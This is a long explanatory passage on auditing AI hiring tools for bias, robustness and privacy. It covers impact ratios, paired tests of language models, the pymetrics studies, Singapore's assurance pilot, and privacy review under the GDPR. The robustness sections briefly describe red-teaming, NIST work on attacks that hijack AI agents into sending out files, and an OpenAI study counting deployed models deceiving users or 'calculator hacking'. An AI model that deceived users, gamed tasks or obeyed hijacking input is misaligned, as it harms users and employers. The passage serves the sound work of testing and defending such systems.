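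On 8 December 2026 the US EEOC voted to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused such data to make decisions based on race or sex. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove. The reports covered workers, not applicants, so auditors could not have used them to calculate selection rates. But some employers may now keep fewer demographic records overall.

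Tomar proposes nine things that a fairness audit should disclose when demographic data is incomplete. Tomar assumes that the auditor compares several remedies for bias and recommends one.

| What the report should state | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every remedy the auditor considered | Mistaking a change in the list of options for a real effect |
| The rule for choosing a remedy, including how much accuracy it may cost | Reading a recommendation without knowing its basis |
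| Which remedies produced identical predictions | Mistaking a new name for a new model |
| How much the results vary between reruns with complete data | Blaming missing data for random variation |
| How many people's groups are known and unknown | Taking the client's word for how complete the data is |
| Whether data is missing more often for some groups | Assuming that the gaps affect everyone equally |
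| Gaps between combined groups, such as black women and white men | Missing harm that separate figures for race and sex conceal |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside overall accuracy | Mistaking levelling down for harm to one group |
| Which group is worst served, and how often that changes between reruns | Treating an unstable result as settled |

An auditor who measures bias without recommending a remedy can skip the first three. The others take little work, since they mostly involve rerunning an analysis or reporting existing figures.

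Tomar supports the list with an experiment that hid some or all of the demographic labels. The recommended remedy changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were hidden, and in 53.8% of comparisons between two runs with complete labels, because each run used different random choices and a different sample. This is a good argument for reporting the variation between reruns, but it does not show that missing data is harmless. The experiment hid the labels only from the models and remedies, and still used them to measure the results. A real auditor often lacks the labels at that stage too.

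### Paired tests of language models

An auditor can measure bias without applicants' demographic data by running a paired test, which involves submitting the same application twice and changing only details that suggest race or sex, such as the name. Social scientists have tested human employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years. This method suits language models well because a model can rate thousands of versions of an application without detecting that they are copies.

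Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and other clues, then had eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate the applications. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates. Those models are now old, and other studies from the period found disparities in the opposite direction, so the result is weak evidence about any current product.

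A paired test shows whether the name affects the score when everything else is the same, while an impact ratio shows how groups of real applicants fare with all their differences. Suppose the supermarket's tool ignores names but deducts ten points for a career break. Changing Daniel to Danielle would make no difference, so the tool would pass the paired test, but it could still select far fewer women if more of them had taken breaks. Conversely, a tool might deduct three points from every woman when the women who apply are better qualified than the men. Its impact ratio could still be 1.0, and only the paired test would reveal the deduction.

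When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, GPT-3.5's impact ratios barely changed. Language models could also often infer an applicant's race and gender from what remained. An employer that hides names from a model would pass a paired test based on names, but passing would be weak evidence that race and sex no longer affect applicants' scores.

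Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote synthetic profiles and gave each one six names in turn, suggesting a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. They collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. In some runs the model decided immediately, and in others it first reasoned step by step or simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Although the study describes these as agents, each decision was a single request and no model used tools. An agent that looks up candidates online could behave differently.

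Language models often score the same file differently from one run to the next, so the auditor has to separate the effect of the name from this noise. Morla and colleagues found that this is easy to get wrong, and that they had done so in an earlier draft, which compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two runs on the same file. Six numbers tend to spread out more than two by chance alone. Two dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4.1.

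For scores that follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. The draft had found a ratio of 2.4 and treated it as substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two. Comparing six names with six noisy scores instead reduced the number of results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10 of 40. Most of those ten came from Llama, whose repeated scores varied so little that there was almost no noise to compare with.

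Morla and colleagues also checked whether any group consistently scored lower than the others. They shuffled the group labels within each set of six files 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. All four were in hiring, and files with names suggesting white men scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

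Only one of the 34 had an impact ratio below 0.8. There, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the files with white men's names and 64.6% of those with black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Since the researchers chose the hiring profiles and used only 24, this is a reason for further testing and not a finding about real applicants. Names also suggest class, and with five names per group it is hard to tell a reaction to race from a reaction to particular names.

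Other recent tests suggest that auditors shouldn't generalise from one model or task to another. Morla and colleagues cite a study by An and colleagues of about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities, in which the direction of the disparities varied. They also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructing models not to discriminate reduced disparities in simple tests but not in tests with realistic detail. An auditor of the supermarket's tool should therefore test it with its actual instructions and real job advertisements.

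### Auditing individual decisions

Barach proposes a counterfactual audit that checks, for every decision, whether the applicant's result would have been different if they had been a man or white. The auditor replaces the applicant's protected attributes with those of an advantaged group, keeps everything else the same and runs the tool again. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of those attributes, and the auditor flags the decision if the outcome changes.

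Barach tested the method on models trained with two public datasets, one of which records people's incomes and characteristics such as sex, race and education. In that test, a high income counted as advancing to the next stage. About 0.9% of the model's decisions rejected someone who would have advanced with the advantaged attributes. With those attributes, one applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The method also lists the factors responsible, but it derives them from a simpler approximation of the model. The three factors it listed for this applicant accounted for only about 21.5 points of the 38-point rise.

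The method can also rank decisions for human review. Barach reports that reviewers who looked at the top 5% would find 55% of the applicants harmed by the model's use of protected attributes. But Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose rejection changes when the tool runs again, so an auditor who can rerun every application can identify all of them without the ranking.

Reversing every flagged decision still left the impact ratios below 0.8. In the income data, the ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-white people. The remaining gaps came from differences between the groups in factors that the audit treated as legitimate, such as education and working hours. Barach built the models for the study, so a commercial tool could have much smaller gaps. But its auditor would still have to decide which factors to treat as legitimate, and if those included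 career breaks, this kind of audit would never flag the women who lost points for them.

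## Why can a system pass a bias audit and still disadvantage a group?

One reason is that the auditor may have added together the results for different jobs. Suppose the supermarket uses its scoring tool to fill warehouse jobs and office jobs, and 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each type.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
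| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Office | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and chance is unlikely to explain either result because z is about 2.8 in both. But the ratio for the two jobs' applicants combined is 1.0. The extra office jobs for group B don't help its members who wanted to work in the warehouse.

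Pooling applicants for two jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, whatever their group. In group A, 80 people apply to the warehouse and 20 to the office, while in group B, 20 apply to the warehouse and 80 to the office. The pooled selection rates are 68% for group A and 32% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.47.

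### One vendor's four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found disparities in real hiring data even though the pooled ratio passed. The study covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

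Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. For the average position, 58% of applicants scored above 0.5, which the study counted as "recommended".

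When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

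Hundreds of tests will produce some statistically significant results by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%, of which perhaps four would be false alarms. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure may still matter in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

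| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Average ratio across positions | Positions with adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.870 | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.839 | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.916 | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.962 | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |

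The 82 positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants, who submitted many more applications, is about 29,300.

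The average ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants differs from the pooled 0.90 because the researchers calculated it differently. They got the pooled ratio by dividing one overall selection rate by another. For the average, they divided Black applicants' selection rate in each position by the highest rate of any group there, then averaged the ratios. They call this a microaverage, which usually means that positions with more applicants count for more. In the supermarket example, each group has a ratio of 1.0 in one job and 0.67 in the other, so its average is 0.83 even though the pooled ratio is 1.0.

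This also explains why white applicants average 0.962 despite having the highest pooled rate, since another group had the highest rate in some positions. Even an unbiased tool would produce averages below 1.0, because some group usually comes out ahead by chance. The 0.839 average is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the count of positions. It is also above 0.8, so an auditor who reported only that number might still have passed the tool.

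Averaging across similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, but 8 of 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Only the architecture and engineering group had average ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. She said this was roughly the pattern in the data. But 82 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants and only four on white applicants, so positions with small gaps or none probably raised the overall ratio more than disparities in the other direction did.

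According to Stanford (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools produced these disparities. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the employers had a lawful justification for them. About a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and US law would not have covered many of the others.

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount the affected positions and people. That seems likely, although missing answers could raise or lower the ratio for any one position. The researchers also treated "not recommended" as a rejection. This is plausible when the average position receives 2,404 applications, but clients used the recommendations in different ways and the study did not follow applicants to the final decision. The data come from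 one vendor's games and end in 2022, so they are weak evidence about tools that use language models to read CVs.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

In 2020 pymetrics paid for an audit of the same product. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Four of the eight authors were computer scientists at Northeastern University who carried out the audit, and the other four worked for pymetrics. To protect their independence, the auditors had the money paid to the university as a grant before they delivered any findings, published the contract, and kept their tests secret from the company.

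The auditors examined the code and records for seven completed models and the underlying data for one. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees, but never succeeded. A data scientist could have skipped the test and released a model anyway, so the auditors checked the manual safeguards, including a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

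Their conclusion is compatible with the disparities Bommasani and colleagues found. The test before release used a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each demographic group. A model might select 60% of the white players and 51% of the Black players in that group, a ratio of 0.85. If applicants for a particular finance job play the games differently, the same model might select 60% of the white applicants and 44% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.73.

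Wilson and colleagues recognised that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. The company told them that it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard, but they had agreed not to audit those later tests, examine combinations of race and sex, or question the choice of the four-fifths rule. It is unclear whether the later tests caught any of the 82 positions.

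Researchers at pymetrics had published their own analysis of real applicants, which found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the analysis reported only aggregate results. Bana told HR Dive, a trade publication, the same about the company's earlier published audits. A client who read everything available would have learned that the vendor tested its models before release and that the results looked even on average, but not how the model for its own vacancy treated applicants.

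### When pooling makes sense

Auditors have a good reason to pool data, because many jobs have too few applicants from some groups to test separately. Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, even though the average position had thousands of applications. A gap that could be due to chance at one vacancy may be clearly significant across ten similar ones.

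Pooling is easiest to defend when the same model screens people for similar jobs. If the supermarket hires cashiers at 50 branches with one model and one minimum score, an auditor can reasonably combine the branches and then check whether any large branch looks different. Pooling cashiers with finance analysts would be much harder to justify. The auditor could instead calculate the gap within each job and average the gaps, which removes the distortion caused by groups applying for different jobs. But gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the report should also show how much the gaps vary between jobs.

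Bommasani and colleagues want auditors and regulators to measure adverse impact for each position, and they acknowledge that this may conflict with New York City's guidance on its bias audit law. In the guidance's example, a vendor gives the auditor data from several employers. As they read it, the sample calculation merges all the data without distinguishing between positions or even employers.

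Employers have their own reason to ask for separate results. Bana told Dunham that the hiring company bears the legal risk, although Dunham notes that the judge in a lawsuit against the vendor Workday has ruled that a vendor can be treated as an employer too. The supermarket could ask for figures for all the vendor's clients and separate figures for its own vacancies. If it has too few applicants to produce its own figures, it should at least know that nobody has tested the tool on people like them.

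### Repeated rejections

Even an auditor who checks every position separately can miss a problem that arises when many employers use the same vendor. If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, about 6% of the people who apply to all three will get three rejections. If all three use the same model and the same cut-off, 40% will. The selection rates at each employer are the same in both cases.

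The pymetrics data show a milder version of this effect. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. A rough calculation from the average rejection rate suggests that independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 20 people.

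For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured employers' callbacks, not a model's recommendations.

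The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But someone choosing among related jobs would have to apply for about 25 to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. An ordinary bias audit would not detect this pattern of repeated rejection because it compares groups, and the people affected may not share a race or sex.

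### An even result from an uneven process

Auditors can also miss a disparity by looking at only one point in the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes Eticas's audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with employers. When a vacancy arrives, a staff member turns the requirements into search terms and filters for TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The platform returns profiles, the staff member picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

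The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, but the shortlists were less balanced between women and men.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
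|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for jobs that were better paid or full-time. They were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 a year lower, and they were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. The agency could have reported that it placed men and women about equally without noticing these differences.

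The even result is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after it sends employers a shortlist. The shortlisting data lack gender for 24% of the records. They also lack candidates' skills and experience, which might explain part of the gap.

Galdón-Clavell presents the audit as evidence that auditors should examine the whole process and not just the model. The Barcelona data support this only in part, since the overall hiring figure already includes decisions by staff and employers. An audit of the model alone would have compared the profiles TalentClue returned with those it left out, but the agency has no record of the profiles left out. The platform lets staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not disclose how it ranks candidates. The auditors could therefore show where women fell behind but not whether the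 software or the staff caused it.

An audit's findings would also have depended on the year it covered. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over that period, which alone would have narrowed the gap somewhat. But the gap also fell as a share of the overall rate, from about 36% to 14%, so women's relative position seems to have improved.

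### Tools made from several suppliers' parts

Small disparities at different stages can add up to a large one. Suppose a platform returns the profiles of 50% of men and 45% of women. Staff shortlist 20% of those men and 18% of those women, and employers hire 10% of the men and 9% of the women on the shortlist. Each stage has an impact ratio of 0.90 and passes the four-fifths rule. Over the whole process, employers hire women at 73% of the rate for men, which is below the rule's 80% threshold.

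The same thing can happen inside a single product, because vendors often build hiring tools from other companies' components. One supplier may provide the parser that extracts information from a CV and another the model that ranks candidates, while the employer sets the minimum score. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that each part can look unbiased by itself and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others.

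For example, the supermarket's parser might correctly leave the employment field blank for any year in which an applicant had no job. The ranking model might have performed well in tests on complete records but still deduct points for blanks because it treats them as missing information. If women have taken more career breaks, they lose more points. This may hardly matter if the minimum score is low, but a high minimum could exclude many of them. Testing the parser and the ranking model separately would not reveal the problem.

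Sharma and Molamohammadi argue from existing research and laws, not new measurements, so they do not show how often this happens. They illustrate it with a fictional employer whose vendor buys another company and, midway through the contract, adds that company's ranking model to the product. The vendor's fairness documents describe an older version. When a recruiter notices that the tool is rejecting an unusual number of people from certain groups, the vendor blames the minimum score the employer set, and the employer blames the model. Neither can tell whether the problem began before the takeover or fix it alone.

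They go further and claim that nobody could see enough to audit the combined system even if all the companies cooperated. This seems too strong. An employer can calculate an impact ratio from its own records of who applied and whom the tool selected, without knowing anything about the parts. Finding the cause is harder, but an auditor with the companies' cooperation could rerun old applications while changing one component at a time.

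That would require records that many companies don't keep. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers and vendors log which version of the system and which settings produced each decision, and that auditors test the system's parts both separately and together. They also suggest audits at least quarterly and after major updates, and contracts that state who must fix a disparity and by when.

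## How does an auditor test robustness?

An auditor tests robustness by changing the conditions a system works under and measuring how much worse it performs. The people and data it handles might change, its inputs might contain errors or unfamiliar wording, or someone might attack it. Each possibility needs its own test, because a scoring tool that copes with spelling mistakes may still do badly when the supermarket opens stores in a new region or when an applicant tries to fool it.

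### When the people or the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. The vendor might have trained its tool on applications to city stores in 2023, while the supermarket now uses it in small towns, where applicants have different job histories. To test for this, the auditor runs the tool on applications from places, dates or groups that the training data did not include, and measures how much accuracy drops. Accuracy could mean how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, although that would not show whether the applicants it favours do the job well.

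Developers often test a system on a random sample set aside from their own data, which is easier than testing it under new conditions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, treats such a sample as the weakest check on whether results will carry over to new conditions. Failing the test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it shows little because the sample comes from the same places and dates as the rest of the data.

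A system can also depend on clues that are missing when the system is most needed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals about this. For example, a model might predict infections accurately from past records partly because doctors had already ordered blood tests for the patients they were worried about. It could do much worse on patients whom no doctor suspects yet.

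Average accuracy can hide all of these problems. An auditor might measure it by checking 1,000 of the supermarket's applications and counting how often the tool agrees with recruiters.

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stores | 380 of 400 (95%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| New stores | 90 of 100 (90%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Accuracy is 91% overall, 77% at the new stores and 88% in the second half of the year. Only when the auditor splits the results by both store and date is it clear that the tool got more than a third of cases wrong at new stores after June. The auditor might then discover that those stores switched to a job board whose forms list employment dates differently.

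The auditor can split the results by age, sex or first language in the same way, but each group then has fewer cases, so its estimate is less precise. If a system gets 64 of 100 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 54% to 73%. If it gets 16 of 25 right, which is also 64%, the interval is about 45% to 80%.

As with fairness measures, the auditor and the client should agree before testing on what counts as failing, such as any group of stores scoring more than ten points below the average. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, allows companies to revise a threshold after testing if they document the evidence for doing so.

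### When inputs contain errors or new wording

In a perturbation test, the auditor alters inputs in ways that should make no difference and counts how many outputs change. For a CV, this could mean adding typing errors, reordering the sections or replacing "managed a shop" with "ran a shop". The auditor doesn't need to know the right score, because both versions should get roughly the same one. A sensible definition of failure would take the cut-off into account. If the supermarket interviews everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant whose score changes from 71 to 69 loses an interview, while a larger change from 80 to 91 doesn't affect who is interviewed.

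In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured robustness for 15 language models working as agents. They divided each agent's accuracy on altered tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the result at 1. An agent that completes 90 of 100 tasks, but only 81 after someone rewords the instructions, scores 0.9. Most agents handled simulated technical faults and changes in data formats well, but some were sensitive to rewording.

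This ratio can miss instability. If rewording turns nine right answers into wrong ones and nine wrong answers into right ones, the ratio is still 1.0 even though 18 results have changed. For a tool used on people, the auditor should therefore also report how many decisions changed.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the auditor submits 300 altered CVs and the tool handles all of them correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

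(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A tool that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If the supermarket receives 50,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate means 500 mishandled applications.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 CVs came from applicants over 60, the bound for that group is about 10%.

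The bound also holds only if the auditor would notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug is reported to have no side effects, researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the auditor's checks catch only half of the tool's failures, the bound for 300 clean trials doubles to 2%.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If an auditor makes 30 versions of each of ten CVs, the 300 test cases provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because versions of the same CV tend to succeed or fail together.

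### When someone attacks the system

In an adversarial test, or red-teaming, auditors usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work. The rate that counts as failing depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. IMDA describes Litmus, a service that tests Singapore's government chatbots with 1,600 prompts. By default, Litmus requires 95% of responses to be safe, so up to 80 can be unsafe. But even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for an investigation.

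An auditor can't apply the 3/n bound to an attacker who adapts. The bound assumes each trial is a fresh random draw, but attackers learn from failed attempts and search for the weakest point. Suppose the scoring tool has a flaw that one ordinary application in a million would trigger. A test with 300 ordinary applications would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could exploit it every time and tell other people how. 300 failed attempts with one technique also reveal little about another.

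Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, who studied attacks that hijack AI agents concluded that testing repeated attempts may give more realistic results. They also recommended that evaluators adapt tests as defences improve and look at results for each task as well as the average, since tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters much less than tricking it into sending out personnel files.

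The auditor's report should describe the attackers' skills, methods, access and time instead of giving a bound. The evidence can support a claim such as "Three specialists with black-box access found no successful attack in ten days."

### Applications built on language models

Many vendors build their products on another company's language model. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, published by Singapore's AI safety institute, explains that a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a developer adds its own data, filters and multi-step workflows. An auditor therefore has to test the finished application.

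Because language models' answers vary between runs, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They found that agents able to complete a task often failed it on some runs. If an agent completes a task 80% of the time, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. An auditor who reports only the best attempt would therefore greatly overstate the agent's reliability.

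Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so readers need the accuracy figure too. Across models released over 24 months, they found only small improvements in overall reliability, even as accuracy rose considerably. They used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so other agents could do better or worse.

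Testers also have to grade the answers. Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model instead. IMDA warns that such graders can be inconsistent and may give longer answers higher scores. Grading mistakes matter most when failures are rare. If an application gives 1,000 answers and ten are bad, a grader that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the good answers will report about 29 failures, nearly three times the true number. Experts who review the flagged answers can remove the false alarms, but they will find the missed failure only if they also check answers that passed.

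A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a review by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark. When they dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It included 17 organisations with applications built on language models and 16 outside testing firms. About half of these 33 participants were based in Singapore. Each application had to be in use or heading for use, and the testers had to examine the application itself, not the company's procedures or the underlying model alone. One application, from MIND Interview, screens job candidates. The measures chosen for it were impact ratios by sex, by race and by both combined.

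Finding realistic test data was the biggest difficulty in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, reported by 13 of the 17 projects (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). Few testers could use a standard benchmark, so most wrote their own cases, simulated unusual ones or attacked the application. The testing firm Resaro introduced numerical and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant. Most testers used both human reviewers and language models to judge the answers.

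Testing intermediate steps also proved useful. Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended how often to monitor each patient. The testing firm Softserve checked both the final summary and the facts the application had extracted, and worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. This helped show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

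Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. By the 3/n rule, even if a system passes all 300 independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report wrongly claims that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA's guide repeats the figure, but 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

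The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how outside firms test applications but not how robust those applications were. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, including a hiring agent from impress.ai and a job-matching tool from Jobstreet. That month Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers.

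### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the results of OpenAI's pre-release tests with how its models behaved after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, and repeated the count on real conversations after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

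When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the older tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. Difficult prompts can show how a model behaves in hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

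The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of a behaviour called calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, including the tools the model could use, rather than from changes in what users asked.

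An auditor of the supermarket's tool could use the method by running a new version on last year's real applications. Auditors without access to private records may have to use public data, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative. All the researchers worked for OpenAI and studied its products, so the method still needs testing elsewhere.

Evidence from medicine also suggests caution about benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

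### When the model's supplier updates it

An audit can go out of date even when neither the vendor nor the supermarket changes anything. If the scoring tool runs on another company's language model, that company may update the model, and the new version might be better on average but treat some CVs differently.

Behaviour can also drift between major releases. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in use than when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was updating the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation. But a vendor can change its instructions too, and an auditor who checks only the model's name would miss the change.

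IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, its instructions or the systems connected to it, and using a smaller set for routine checks. The audit report should therefore record the model version, settings and test dates. The supermarket can ask the vendor to keep the same model version where the supplier allows it, or at least to give notice of updates. It can also rerun the same few hundred test applications every week, which could reveal unannounced changes.

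## How does an auditor test privacy?

In a privacy audit, the auditor reviews how a company collects, stores and uses personal data, and tests how much the trained model reveals about the people in its training data. A company can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, the vendor of the supermarket's scoring tool might have had every applicant's permission to use their CV, but its model might still reveal someone's home address to a stranger.

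### Reviewing how a company handles data

An auditor tests privacy partly by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. In the European Union, the main criteria come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. AI developers often rely on the basis called "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains the test for it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a real and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

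Even if the vendor has a good reason to train on old applications, the auditor could ask why it kept the applicants' addresses, and whether people who applied for a job in 2019 would expect a software company to use their CVs. References to illness need a further legal justification, because the GDPR generally prohibits using health data.

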